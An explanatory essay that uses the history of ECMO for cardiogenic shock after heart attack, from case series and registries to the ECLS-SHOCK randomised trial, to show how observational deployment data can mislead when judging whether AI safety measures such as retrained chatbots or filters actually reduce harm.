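# Registries versus randomised trials: what ECLS-SHOCK suggests about judging AI safety measures from deployment data

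## ECMO, AI safeguards and the kinds of study used to judge them

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) is a treatment in which a pump and an artificial lung outside the body take over some or all of the work of the heart and lungs. Hospitals use it in several emergencies, including cardiogenic shock after a heart attack, in which the damaged heart pumps too little blood to keep the other organs working. ECMO use grew more than tenfold in ten years, while the evidence for it in these patients came from three small trials and from observational studies, in which doctors choose whom to treat and researchers look at the results afterwards. Thiele, Zeymer and colleagues (2023) then reported on ECLS-SHOCK, a trial that randomly assigned 420 patients to treatment with or without early ECMO, and found that early ECMO did not reduce deaths.

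Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem. They add measures to reduce harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests, and check their own records to see whether harm falls. Even if it does, it might have fallen without the measure. The history of ECMO raises the worry that a measure can spread widely on encouraging records and then turn out not to help when tested in a randomised trial. It is less clear whether this worry applies to software, because a company can often randomise a software change far more easily than a hospital can randomise emergency care.

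In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They also consider it unclear whether today's safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems, so good evidence about a safeguard on one model may not apply to the next.

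### Cardiogenic shock and the ECMO circuit

A heart attack usually starts when a blockage in a coronary artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. If enough muscle stops working, the heart can no longer keep up the blood pressure, and the brain, kidneys and other organs begin to fail. The entry criteria for ECLS-SHOCK give an idea of how ill these patients are. Their systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) had to be below 90 mm Hg for more than half an hour, unless drugs were holding it up. They also needed a blood level above 3 mmol per litre of lactate, which builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, and at least one outward sign of failing circulation, such as confusion, cold or clammy skin, or very little urine.

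Up to 10% of patients in hospital with a heart attack develop cardiogenic shock, and 40 to 50% of those die within 30 days. Doctors can reopen the blocked artery, usually with a catheter, but they understandably wanted something more. According to *The demise of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation in infarct‐related cardiogenic shock* (Desch, Zeymer and colleagues, 2023), reopening the artery was the only treatment that had lowered mortality in a randomised trial.

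In ECMO, a doctor passes a wide tube, or cannula, through the groin into a large vein, and a pump draws out oxygen-poor blood. The pump pushes this blood through the artificial lung, a set of membranes that let oxygen in and carbon dioxide out, while a heat exchanger replaces lost heat. The blood returns through a second, narrower cannula in an artery. *Extracorporeal life support in cardiogenic shock* (Meuwese, Ramjankhan and colleagues, 2018) gives the range of the pumps as 2 to 10 litres a minute; a healthy adult heart at rest moves about 5. A team can start ECMO almost anywhere, inside a hospital or out, because nobody has to open the chest. ECMO keeps blood moving for the first critical days but does not repair the heart, so it serves as temporary support until the heart recovers or doctors can arrange a permanent pump or a transplant.

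The difficulty is that the ECMO machine drives blood up the aorta towards the heart, while the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, pushes blood the other way. The ventricle therefore has to pump against the machine's flow. This raises its afterload, the resistance it works against, when it is weakest. If the ventricle cannot empty, it stretches, pressure backs up behind it, and fluid can collect in the lungs. Doctors can relieve the ventricle with a second device, which adds its own risks.

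Blood also tends to clot on the artificial surfaces of the circuit, so patients generally receive anti-clotting drugs, which make bleeding more likely. The cannula in the artery can deprive the leg below it of blood. Physiology alone therefore cannot settle whether ECMO saves lives, because it does not show whether the expected benefit of restoring the circulation outweighs the expected harm from the extra load and the bleeding.

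Hospitals expanded their use of ECMO before the balance of its benefits and harms was known. Smaller machines and insertion through the skin had made it easier to use. Becher, Sinning and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Prediction in Patients with Venoarterial Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Cardiopulmonary Support*, counted 93 venoarterial ECMO procedures in Germany in 2007 and 2,849 in 2015, across all conditions. *Role of Venoarterial Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation as a Procedural Support Tool* reports that annual ECMO cases in South Korea rose from 14 in 2004 to 2,387 in 2017, about two-thirds of them for heart failure.

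### An AI safeguard and its deployment data

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include model retraining, filters, user warnings and human review. Deployment data are the records from the system's ordinary use, such as conversations, automatic flags, refusals, account bans, complaints and incident reports.

OpenAI, for example, updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after retraining it to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). The retraining covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and users who rely on the chatbot at the expense of their lives outside it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company judged the result. Staff wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and checked them with outside clinicians. They then estimated how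 often the model's replies to real users fell short of the guides, and compared the new model with the 15 August version.

Those estimates rest on deployment data, but OpenAI also tested the models on conversations it had picked because they were likely to draw a bad reply. These tests compare the models cleanly because both get the same hard cases, but they leave out actual users and what they do next. The gap between tests and real use is even wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) argues that fixed benchmarks cannot show the value of a check on an agent, because the check's effect depends on the situation at that moment and on how the agent behaves afterwards.

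In the ChatGPT example, OpenAI scored the replies but did not measure what happened to the people who read them. Reply quality is here a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters, as blood pressure might stand in for survival in a study of shock.

### What stands in for the counterfactual

Anyone who says that ECMO saved a patient, or that a retrained chatbot protected a user, is comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same person without the intervention. Nobody ever observes that second outcome, called the counterfactual. Desch and colleagues divide patients with shock by how ECMO would affect their survival. Some will die with or without it, for instance from causes that have little to do with the circulation, and others will survive either way. ECMO can save only the remaining patients, and a survivor's record does not show whether he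 or she was one of them. Every study therefore needs a substitute for the counterfactual, and the main designs differ in where they get it.

An uncontrolled series reports the outcomes of treated cases without a comparison group, as when a hospital writes up its last thirty ECMO patients. Readers can only compare the results with what they already expect. If about half of patients with shock usually die, and only a third of these thirty did, ECMO looks good, provided the thirty were typical. A company that publishes the number of dangerous requests its filter blocked last month also gives no comparison group, but here readers may have no idea what number to expect.

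A registry is a standing collection of records on patients who have a disease or were treated with a device, and whose doctors chose the treatment. *Cardiogenic shock* (Warren, Morrow and Proudfoot, 2024) distinguishes registries that enrol everyone with shock from those that enrol only patients on a particular device. The registry of the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization has existed since 1990, and 634 centres contribute to its adult cardiac group, but it includes only patients who received ECMO. On its own, it is a very large series with no control group, and adding more patients would not fix that.

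When a registry also covers untreated patients, analysts can compare deaths among those who received ECMO with deaths among those who did not, using the untreated group to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without it. But doctors choose whom to treat, often for reasons that also affect survival, a problem known as confounding by indication. Even complete records do not remove it. Lang, Kaier and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiogenic shock*, had data on almost every hospital case of cardiogenic shock in Germany from 2007 to 2017, about 384,000 in total. They still warned against using survival on each device to measure how well it works, since doctors may have turned to ECMO for the sickest patients.

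Studies of AI safeguards more often compare periods, because a company tends to give a new model to everyone at about the same time. Earlier conversations then stand in for what would have happened without the new model, and a trend already under way can mislead, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) explains. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 bad replies per thousand sensitive conversations in June, 9 in July and 8 in August. The company changes the model, and in September the figure is 7.5. That is below the summer average of 9 but above the 7 expected if the figure had kept falling by 1 a month, so the change may have made matters slightly worse. Extending the earlier trend gives a better estimate than the average does, but it also fails if something else changed in September. In the ChatGPT case, around the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent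 some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

In a matched cohort, researchers pair each treated patient with an untreated one who has the same recorded characteristics, such as age, other illnesses and prior resuscitation, and exclude patients who have no good match. *Outcomes in Cardiogenic Shock Patients with Ecmo Use* applies this design to hospitals across the United States. The matched patients are clearly a better substitute for the counterfactual than all untreated patients taken together. But matching cannot account for anything missing from the records, such as a doctor's decision to withhold treatment because a patient looked beyond saving. Motivation causes the same problem in studies of AI at work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an organisation can adopt AI and improve at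 the same time without AI being the cause, for example because the people who took it up were keener to begin with.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the intervention. Once the doctors in ECLS-SHOCK had examined a patient's coronary arteries, a web-based system randomly assigned the patient to early ECMO plus the usual treatment or to the usual treatment alone. The group given only the usual treatment, called the control group, stands in for the counterfactual. The two groups differ only by chance, even in characteristics nobody recorded or thought of. To preserve this advantage, researchers normally count patients in the group to which they were assigned, including any who never got the treatment. Lobentanzer (2026) defines this rule, called intention to treat, in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* and notes that it usually gives a smaller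 effect than one would see among actual users.

Software companies routinely run randomised trials called A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets the new version of a product. A holdout group is a random share of users from whom the company withholds a change so that they can be compared with the rest. A trial of a safeguard would give everyone the AI system and switch the safeguard on for a random share of them. Many published trials of AI instead test whether people do better with AI than without it, so they provide little evidence about safeguards.

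Randomisation has drawbacks, and the weaker designs are still useful. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats randomised trials as the strongest evidence of what an algorithm does in practice. But it notes that trial data are scarce while observational data are plentiful, and recommends methods that combine the two. Warren and colleagues also regard randomised trials as the cornerstone, and want registries to help design the next trial.

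### Relative risk, absolute difference and confidence interval

Most of the results in later sections come in three numbers. Take an invented trial with 100 patients in each group, in which 40 treated patients and 50 control patients die. The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second:

40% ÷ 50% = 0.80

A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means fewer deaths with treatment. The absolute difference is 10 percentage points, or one fewer death for every ten patients treated.

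Relative and absolute differences in risk can leave very different impressions when the outcome is rare, as many harms from AI are. A safeguard that cuts some harm from 2 in 10,000 users to 1 in 10,000 has a relative risk of 0.50, which sounds far better than 0.80, but it spares only one user in 10,000. A trial with 10,000 users in each group would find, on average, one case with the safeguard and two without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

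A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. Researchers calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For the invented trial, the interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a small harm, and do not justify concluding either that the treatment works or that it fails. With ten times as many patients and the same death rates, the interval narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88, which excludes 1.

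The usual confidence interval accounts only for chance. If doctors gave the treatment mainly to patients who were more likely to survive anyway, adding more patients to the registry narrows the interval around a biased estimate.

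## What registries and case series reported about ECMO

Before 2023, most of the evidence on ECMO for cardiogenic shock came from hospitals that wrote up the patients they had treated. In *Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for cardiogenic shock and cardiac arrest*, Xie, Phan and colleagues (2015) pooled 22 observational studies of 1,199 adults on ECMO. Short-term survival, measured at up to 30 days, was 52.5% among patients in shock (95% confidence interval 43.7 to 61.2%) and 36.2% among those in cardiac arrest. The researchers concluded that ECMO can improve short-term survival, but wanted large controlled trials to confirm this.

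The pooled data could not show that ECMO improved survival, because every patient in the analysis had received it. The 52.5% survival rate is within the normal range for all patients in shock after a heart attack, of whom 50 to 60% survive for a month. A supporter of ECMO could fairly argue that these patients had refractory shock, which persists despite other treatment, and that most of them would have died without ECMO. That may be true, but the series contain no figure to check it against.

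Pooled survival was 40.2% at hospital discharge, 55.9% at three months and 54.4% at one year. Survival in a single group of patients cannot rise over time, so these figures must come from different sets of studies. The studies that followed patients for longer presumably had healthier patients or better results.

Survival was lower in national records than in the published series. *Procedural volume and outcomes in patients undergoing VA-ECMO support* reports that 10,207 adults in Germany received venoarterial ECMO between 2013 and 2016, and that 60.6% of them died in hospital within 30 days. Part of the gap comes from the mix of patients, since 43% of the German patients had needed resuscitation beforehand. If those patients had survived at Xie's rate for cardiac arrest and the rest at Xie's rate for shock, about 45% of the total would have survived, but only 39% did. The remaining gap could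 be chance, or hospitals with good results may have been more likely to publish. At hospitals that did more than 100 procedures a year, 35% of ECMO patients had been resuscitated beforehand, compared with 49% at hospitals that did 50 or fewer, so a series from a large centre may be a poor guide to results at a small one.

In the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization's registry of treated patients, about 40% of those with cardiogenic shock survived to discharge, according to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* (Talapaneni, Tabraiz and colleagues, 2026).

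The Cardiogenic Shock Working Group registry, a more recent source, also enrols patients who do not receive ECMO. *Clinical outcomes of cardiogenic shock patients supported with VA-ECMO* (2025) describes the 1,728 patients who did receive it, out of 11,244 in shock between 2019 and 2023. Of these, 51% died, and the rate was higher after a heart attack (60%) than in shock from chronic heart failure (42%). The authors call this high mortality. Xie's figure for shock implies a similar death rate, 47.5%, but Xie and colleagues took it as a sign that ECMO can help. Without a comparison group, researchers can draw very different conclusions from similar death rates.

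Complications were common in the Working Group registry. Among patients whose shock followed a heart attack, 56% bled, 16% had a stroke and 17% lost adequate blood flow to a limb. Uncontrolled records are more useful for assessing harms that seldom occur without the device, such as a leg starved of blood below the cannula. They are much less useful for assessing kidney damage, which Xie and colleagues found in 47% of patients on ECMO, because shock itself damages the kidneys.

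### ECMO compared with other pumps

Ouweneel and colleagues (2016), in *Extracorporeal life support during cardiac arrest and cardiogenic shock*, searched for studies with a comparison group. Their search ran to December 2015 and found 13 cohort studies and no randomised trials. Nine studies, with 3,098 patients, covered cardiac arrest. Only four, with 235 patients in total, covered cardiogenic shock after a heart attack, and in all four the control patients had a different mechanical device.

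Two of these shock cohorts compared ECMO with an intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon in the aorta that inflates between heartbeats and deflates as the heart contracts. It adds only about half a litre to a litre of blood flow a minute. Survival at 30 days was 33 percentage points higher with ECMO than with the balloon pump (95% interval 14 to 52). In the other two cohorts, the controls had an Impella or a TandemHeart, pumps that can move around 4 litres a minute. ECMO showed no advantage over those pumps, with survival 3 points lower (interval from 21 points lower to 14 points higher).

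An advantage of 33 points would be very large for this disease, but it comes from 95 patients, 58 of them on ECMO. According to the quality grades in the supplement to Ouweneel and colleagues' paper, neither of the balloon pump studies controlled for age or for resuscitation before admission. The larger one, with 71 of the 95 patients, drew its treated and untreated groups from different cohorts, so its result could include differences between hospitals or periods as well as any effect of ECMO.

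Ouweneel and colleagues acknowledged that the patients on ECMO in their studies tended to be younger and were more likely to have had a blocked artery reopened, both of which improve the chance of survival. They also noted that doctors may have judged some control patients too ill to benefit from ECMO, and that other controls may have died before anyone could start it. Both problems would make ECMO look better than it was. They advised caution but still concluded that survival was higher with ECMO than with the balloon pump.

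In their editorial *Meta-analysis on extracorporeal life support during cardiac arrest*, Rozencwajg and Schmidt objected to comparing survival between devices. The devices provide different amounts of support and doctors use them for different patients, so a difference in survival is hard to interpret.

The results are also hard to reconcile. If ECMO is far better than the balloon pump and no better than the Impella or TandemHeart, then those two pumps should also be far better than the balloon pump. But small randomised trials with a total of 100 patients had found no such difference. Ouweneel and colleagues noted the contradiction and suggested that the studies had enrolled different patients, defined shock differently or were too small.

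IABP-SHOCK II, a much larger trial, assigned 600 patients with shock after a heart attack to a balloon pump or to medical treatment alone. By 30 days, 39.7% of the balloon pump group and 41.3% of the medical treatment group had died, as Talapaneni and colleagues report. If the balloon pump does next to nothing for survival, an advantage of 33 points over it is nearly the same advantage over no device. A benefit that large should be easy to see when researchers compare patients on ECMO with similar patients who did not get it.

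### Matched and adjusted comparisons

Later studies made that comparison and did not find the benefit. *Adjusted mortality of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for acute myocardial infarction patients* (Choe, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a Korean heart attack registry to study 300 patients in cardiogenic shock. Of the 39 who received ECMO with a balloon pump, 84.8% died within 30 days, compared with 49% of the 261 who did not receive ECMO.

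The patients on ECMO had much weaker hearts, which may explain some of the difference in those figures. Their left ventricle pushed out about 33% of its blood with each beat, compared with 48% in the other group, and they were six times as likely to have had their heart attack in the left main coronary artery, which feeds most of the left ventricle. Choe and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients die in two groups; a value above 1 here means faster deaths with ECMO. The raw ratio was 1.97. When they reweighted the patients so that the two groups resembled each other in age, sex and other recorded characteristics, the ratio fell to 1.44. The interval around that estimate, from 0.42 to 3.17, includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

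The authors add that patients who survive the first month on ECMO might do better in the long run. Only about six of the 39 survived that long, so the evidence for this is very weak.

*Sex-specific outcomes in acute myocardial infarction-associated cardiogenic shock* (Beckmeyer, Feld and colleagues, 2024) used German insurance claims from 2014 and 2015 for 10,023 people with shock after a heart attack, 477 of whom received ECMO. In-hospital mortality was almost equal, at 59.1% with ECMO and 56.6% without, even though the ECMO patients were about 11 years younger and should have done better for that reason. After adjustment for age and other illnesses, ECMO was associated with a higher risk of death, with hazard ratios of 1.59 in men and 1.51 in women.

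This result does not show that ECMO kills people, because the analysis could not properly adjust for how severe each patient's shock was. Insurance claims contain diagnoses and procedures but usually not blood pressure or lactate. In the same model, chronic heart failure and an earlier heart attack were also associated with a *lower* risk of death, which is hard to believe of patients in shock and suggests that the claims missed something important about them.

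*Mechanical circulatory support for cardiogenic shock* (Low, Ling and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary. It combines 38 studies with 48,749 patients, and includes only randomised trials (13) and cohorts matched on a propensity score (25). A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving the treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Pairing patients with similar scores balances many of these characteristics at once. The paper uses a network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect evidence. For example, it can estimate the effect of ECMO against no device by combining studies that compare ECMO with a balloon pump and studies that compare a balloon pump with no device.

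The odds ratio for death with ECMO alone, compared with no device, was 0.99, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.30. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Mortality was 0.3 percentage points lower with ECMO, with an interval from 6.2 points lower to 5.5 points higher. Low and colleagues rated the certainty of this estimate as very low because it was imprecise and came mostly from matched cohorts.

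The 0.99 combines ECMO trials with matched cohorts, so it does not show what the cohorts alone found. Low and colleagues tested whether the two designs gave different answers about ECMO and found no significant difference (p = 0.57). If the designs really agreed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. With so few trials, the test could easily have missed a moderate disagreement, though it would have been less likely to miss one as large as the 33 points in the balloon pump cohorts.

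Earlier network meta-analyses point the same way, though less clearly. *Mortality in cardiogenic shock patients receiving mechanical circulatory support* (2022) combined 39 studies, including observational ones, and found no significant difference in 30-day deaths between ECMO and medical treatment. Another analysis, which also included unadjusted observational studies, found that ECMO lowered mortality. Halving the weight of every non-randomised study eliminated the benefit of ECMO used alone.

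The observational evidence on ECMO was therefore mixed before ECLS-SHOCK. The uncontrolled series could not estimate a benefit, and the large reported benefit came from two small cohorts with poor controls. Researchers who compared more similar patients mostly found little or no benefit, and sometimes apparent harm. Anyone who had ranked the studies by the quality of their comparison groups would have been less surprised by the trial's result.

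In cardiac arrest, Ouweneel and colleagues found that 30-day survival was 13 percentage points higher with ECMO, and the result was similar in the five studies that used matching. So matching does not always make a benefit disappear, although a matched comparison can still be wrong.

The other complication is the combination of ECMO and a balloon pump. Low and colleagues found an odds ratio for death of 0.54 (0.33 to 0.86) against no device, with mortality about 12 percentage points lower. For the balloon pump alone, the odds ratio was 1.01. Two devices that achieve nothing separately may work well together, because the balloon makes it easier for the left ventricle to empty against the flow from the ECMO machine. But the estimate comes from four studies and largely from matched cohorts. In most studies it was also unclear whether patients got both devices at once or got the second one later,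 in which case they had to survive long enough to receive it. Choe and colleagues studied the same combination in Korea and found no benefit, though with only 39 treated patients. Low and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, and a randomised trial, ANCHOR, was under way to test it.

### Why hospitals adopted ECMO anyway

Most of this better evidence came too late to influence the spread of ECMO. German hospitals recorded 4,549 venoarterial ECMO cases in 2018, according to *Insight into ECMO, mortality and ARDS*. Doctors looking for a summary of the evidence shortly before then would have found Xie's pooled survival rate and Ouweneel's comparison with the balloon pump.

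Hospital mortality among the German patients fell from 73% in 2007 to 59% in 2012, but rose to 66% in 2013 and was still 66% in 2018. *Role of Venoarterial Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation as a Procedural Support Tool* reports that mortality in South Korea was about 60% throughout the years when ECMO use was growing. A flat death rate gave doctors no sign that ECMO was working, but it does not prove that ECMO was useless, because doctors may have been extending it to sicker patients.

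The balloon pump's failure in a large trial, IABP-SHOCK II, was probably one reason for the growth. European guidelines then advised against using the pump routinely, and doctors who still wanted to support a failing heart turned to other devices, including ECMO, which no large trial had tested. The German figures fit this account. The deaths and death rates in *Insight into ECMO, mortality and ARDS* imply roughly 575 cases in 2012, the year IABP-SHOCK II came out, and about 2,270 in 2013. The rise is suspiciously abrupt, and changes in how hospitals coded the procedure may account for some of it.

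Smaller machines and easier insertion had also made ECMO practical for ordinary hospitals. *ECMO use in Germany* (Bercker, Petroff and colleagues, 2021) counted 29,929 uses of ECMO of all types at 510 German hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Each hospital averaged only about eight a year, so the treatment had spread well beyond a few specialist centres.

ECMO also seemed promising because it supplies far more blood flow than a balloon pump. Desch and colleagues, who include the leaders of ECLS-SHOCK, recall that this created high expectations and describe the use of ECMO as having become almost inflationary. There was already some reason for doubt. In a randomised trial with 41 patients, the TandemHeart improved blood flow more than the balloon pump did, but 43% of patients died within 30 days with the TandemHeart and 45% with the balloon pump. Blood flow is a surrogate for survival, and Talapaneni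 and colleagues describe the same pattern across temporary heart pumps, which improved circulation without improving survival.

European and American guidelines on reopening blocked arteries gave ECMO a weak recommendation, saying that doctors "may" consider it. *ECMO-treatment in patients with acute lung failure, cardiogenic, and septic shock* notes that guidelines recommended ECMO as a rescue therapy for severe cases despite limited evidence that it worked in cardiogenic shock. A weak recommendation leaves the decision to doctors, who have an obvious reason to try whatever is available when a patient is dying.

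In 2016, Ouweneel and colleagues called for a randomised trial of ECMO, but noted that many randomised trials in such patients had stopped early because they could not enrol enough people. They suggested large registries as a first step, to identify the patients most likely to benefit.

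## What ECLS-SHOCK and the other ECMO trials found

Earlier trials had struggled to recruit, but ECLS-SHOCK enrolled enough patients to give a usable answer. Between June 2019 and November 2022, doctors at 44 hospitals in Germany and Slovenia screened 877 patients and randomised 420. Three did not consent, which left 209 in the ECMO group and 208 in the control group.

ECLS-SHOCK enrolled patients aged 18 to 80 whose doctors planned to reopen the blocked artery. Thiele and colleagues required a lactate level above 3 mmol per litre because they expected sicker patients to gain the most from ECMO. They excluded anyone who had needed more than 45 minutes of resuscitation or whose shock had a mechanical cause, such as a ruptured heart wall. The enrolled patients were very ill, with a median lactate level of 6.9 mmol per litre, and 77.7% had already been resuscitated.

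In the ECMO group, doctors started ECMO in the catheterisation laboratory before, during or after they reopened the artery. Patients stayed on it for a median of 2.7 days. In the control group, doctors were supposed to avoid ECMO under the protocol, but they could use a balloon pump or an Impella if a patient got worse according to set criteria.

The researchers planned the trial assuming that 49% of patients would die without ECMO and 35% with it. They calculated that 394 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large, and recruited 420 to allow for withdrawals. A fall of 14 percentage points would mean one life saved for every seven patients treated, which would be a large benefit for any treatment. If the true benefit had been 5 points, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in five chance of detecting it.

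### Deaths and complications

Within 30 days, 100 patients in the ECMO group (47.8%) and 102 in the control group (49.0%) had died. The relative risk was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.19. In absolute terms, mortality was 1.2 percentage points lower with ECMO, and the interval runs from about 11 points lower to 8 points higher. The forecast was exactly right for the control group but wrong by about 13 points for the ECMO group.

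Death rates in the two groups were still similar after a year, at 55.0% in the ECMO group and 55.8% in the control group, according to the American College of Cardiology (ACC) in *ExtraCorporeal Life Support for acute myocardial infarction complicated by cardiogenic shock* (2023).

ECMO did cause harm. Moderate or severe bleeding occurred in 23.4% of the ECMO group and 9.6% of the control group. That is about one extra bleed for every seven patients treated, and the researchers had hoped to save one life for every seven. Blood vessel damage that needed a procedure or surgery was also more common with ECMO (11.0% against 3.8%). Among patients who needed a ventilator, the median time on it was 7 days in the ECMO group and 5 in the control group. Strokes and clots that travelled to other parts of the body were rare, with eight cases in the ECMO group and six in the control group.

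ECMO did not stabilise patients' circulation sooner; the median time was 3.1 days in both groups. Fewer patients needed dialysis or similar kidney support in the ECMO group (8.1%) than in the control group (13.9%). However, the confidence interval just includes no difference (relative risk 0.58, 0.33 to 1.03), and among so many outcomes one or two will look promising by chance.

In *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation complications are not causal for mortality*, Thevathasan, Alyahoud and colleagues (2025) used the trial's data to test whether ECMO had saved some patients but killed a similar number through bleeding. Bleeding was the main cause of death in only four patients. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate event, found no sign that bleeding or damaged vessels had raised the death rate. This is weaker evidence than the trial's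 randomised comparison, because chance did not decide who bled. Patients who died in the first few hours also had little time to develop a complication, which would make complications look less deadly than they are.

Extra strain on the heart is another possible explanation. Among patients who received drugs to support the circulation, 43.3% of those in the ECMO group got dobutamine, which makes the heart contract harder, compared with 30.3% of controls. Thiele and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the higher afterload that ECMO imposes. Alternatively, ECMO may have made little difference to most patients. About a quarter of the deaths followed brain injury, which better blood flow afterwards could not undo. More than half of the deaths in each group came from shock that did not respond to treatment, so ECMO often failed to correct the problem it was meant to treat.

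### Survival in the first days

The published survival curve comes with a count of the patients who were alive and still in follow-up at each point:

| Days after randomisation | ECMO group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 209 | 208 |
| 5 | 161 (77%) | 146 (70%) |
| 10 | 136 (65%) | 120 (58%) |
| 15 | 119 (57%) | 109 (52%) |
| 20 | 109 (52%) | 105 (50%) |
| 25 | 107 (51%) | 104 (50%) |
| 30 | 105 (50%) | 100 (48%) |

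The ECMO group's early survival advantage had almost disappeared by day 30. On day 5, about 23% of the ECMO group had died, compared with 30% of the control group, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported that ECMO cut deaths by nearly a quarter. The gap remained on day 10, but over the next 20 days the number of surviving patients fell by 31 in the ECMO group and by 20 in the control group.

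The early lead may be due to chance. If ECMO had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one on day 5 would still turn up about one time in nine. But the pattern would also fit ECMO postponing some deaths without preventing them, since the machine can keep blood moving for a while in someone whose heart will not recover. Either way, survival at day 5 was a poor surrogate for survival at day 30. Most patients had come off ECMO by day 5, so a hospital that judged the treatment by how many people were alive when ECMO ended could easily have been misled.

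### The smaller trials and the pooled analysis

Three smaller randomised trials had reported results before ECLS-SHOCK. The earliest was very small and found that ECMO had no effect on the heart's pumping function after 30 days.

ECMO-CS was larger, with 117 patients whose shock was severe or quickly getting worse, whether or not a heart attack had caused it. It compared immediate ECMO with using ECMO only if the patient deteriorated. Its main outcome combined death, a further cardiac arrest and the use of another support device. *Mechanical Support in Myocardial Infarction Complicated by Cardiogenic Shock* (Aurigemma, Mangner and colleagues, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 0.72 in favour of immediate ECMO, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.21).

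That outcome favoured immediate ECMO, because patients in the waiting group counted as failures if they went on to ECMO, while patients in the other group were on it from the beginning. De Backer, Donker and colleagues (2024) report in *Mechanical circulatory support in cardiogenic shock* that 39% of the waiting group received rescue ECMO. Even with this advantage, immediate ECMO did not do clearly better, and deaths alone did not differ between the groups.

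EURO SHOCK shows how hard these trials are to run. It was meant to enrol 428 patients who were still in shock half an hour after doctors had tried to reopen the artery. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment, and the trial stopped after two years with 35 patients from 15 hospitals in six countries. Banning, Sabaté and colleagues report in *Venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation or standard care in patients with cardiogenic shock* that 43.8% of the ECMO group and 61.1% of the control group died within 30 days. After a year, 51.8% and 81.5% had died.

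These differences are larger than the one ECLS-SHOCK was designed to detect, but they come from only 35 patients. By day 30, seven patients had died in the ECMO group and eleven in the control group. Two more deaths in the first group and two fewer in the second would have made the death rates about equal. The hazard ratio was 0.56, with an interval from 0.21 to 1.45. The controls also arrived with a higher average lactate level (8.2 against 5.9 mmol per litre), which suggests they were sicker, and chance can easily produce such an imbalance in a trial this small. Five of the 17 patients assigned to ECMO never received it, and bleeding was again more common in the ECMO group. Banning and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether ECMO works.

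A later analysis pooled individual records from all four trials, covering 567 patients with shock after a heart attack. De Backer and colleagues report its result as an odds ratio of 0.93 for death at 30 days (interval 0.66 to 1.29). Nearly three-quarters of the patients came from ECLS-SHOCK, so this is mostly the same evidence. The smaller trials, taken together, slightly favour ECMO but do not change the overall conclusion. If 49% of patients die without early ECMO, the lower end of the interval corresponds to about 39% dying with it, so the pooled data are compatible with a benefit of about 10 percentage points.

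### Objections to ECLS-SHOCK

Many patients in the control group also received mechanical support. Doctors put 26 controls (12.5%) on ECMO, most of them within a day, and gave another 28 a different pump, usually an Impella. In the ECMO group, 17 patients (8.1%) never received ECMO, including four who died before doctors could start it. These crossovers make the groups' treatment more alike and can hide a real effect.

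It is possible to estimate how much they hid. Doctors used ECMO in 91.9% of one group and 12.5% of the other, a difference of 79 points instead of the ideal 100. Suppose that assignment to a group changed a patient's chance of survival only by changing whether he or she got ECMO. Dividing the difference in deaths by the difference in ECMO use then gives the effect on the patients whose treatment depended on their group:

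1.2 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

So crossover hardly changes the best estimate, but it widens the interval, which now runs from about 14 points lower to 11 points higher and just about reaches the benefit the trial was designed to find. Thiele and colleagues also analysed patients by the treatment they received and found similar results, but that comparison is no longer randomised.

This calculation leaves out the Impella pumps, which may have saved some controls. The DanGer Shock trial later found that an Impella lowered mortality in selected patients by about 13 points. If the 28 controls who received another pump benefited as much, the pumps saved three or four of them, which would lower the control group's death rate by less than 2 points.

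De Backer and colleagues go further, arguing that the trial never compared ECMO with medical treatment alone, because the controls had medical treatment plus whatever device their doctor thought necessary. That is true, so the trial cannot show what would happen in a hospital without pumps. But most specialist hospitals have pumps and must decide whether to give ECMO to every such patient at once or wait to see who needs it, and ECLS-SHOCK came close to testing that choice.

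Another criticism of ECLS-SHOCK is that doctors rarely used a second device to relieve the load that ECMO puts on the left ventricle, which is called unloading. Only 5.8% of the patients assigned to ECMO had one, compared with 22% in ECMO-CS. ECMO might have saved lives if doctors had unloaded the ventricle more often. Non-randomised studies support this idea, though the patients who got the second device may have differed from those who didn't. These studies also found more bleeding and vascular damage with unloading. Aurigemma and colleagues note that no randomised trial has shown a benefit from routine unloading after a heart attack. They also cite an analysis of DanGer Shock in which 64.3% of patients on both an Impella and ECMO had major bleeding, against 24.5% on an Impella alone. The patients who needed both were surely sicker, so the second device does not explain the whole gap, but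 unloading still carries risks.

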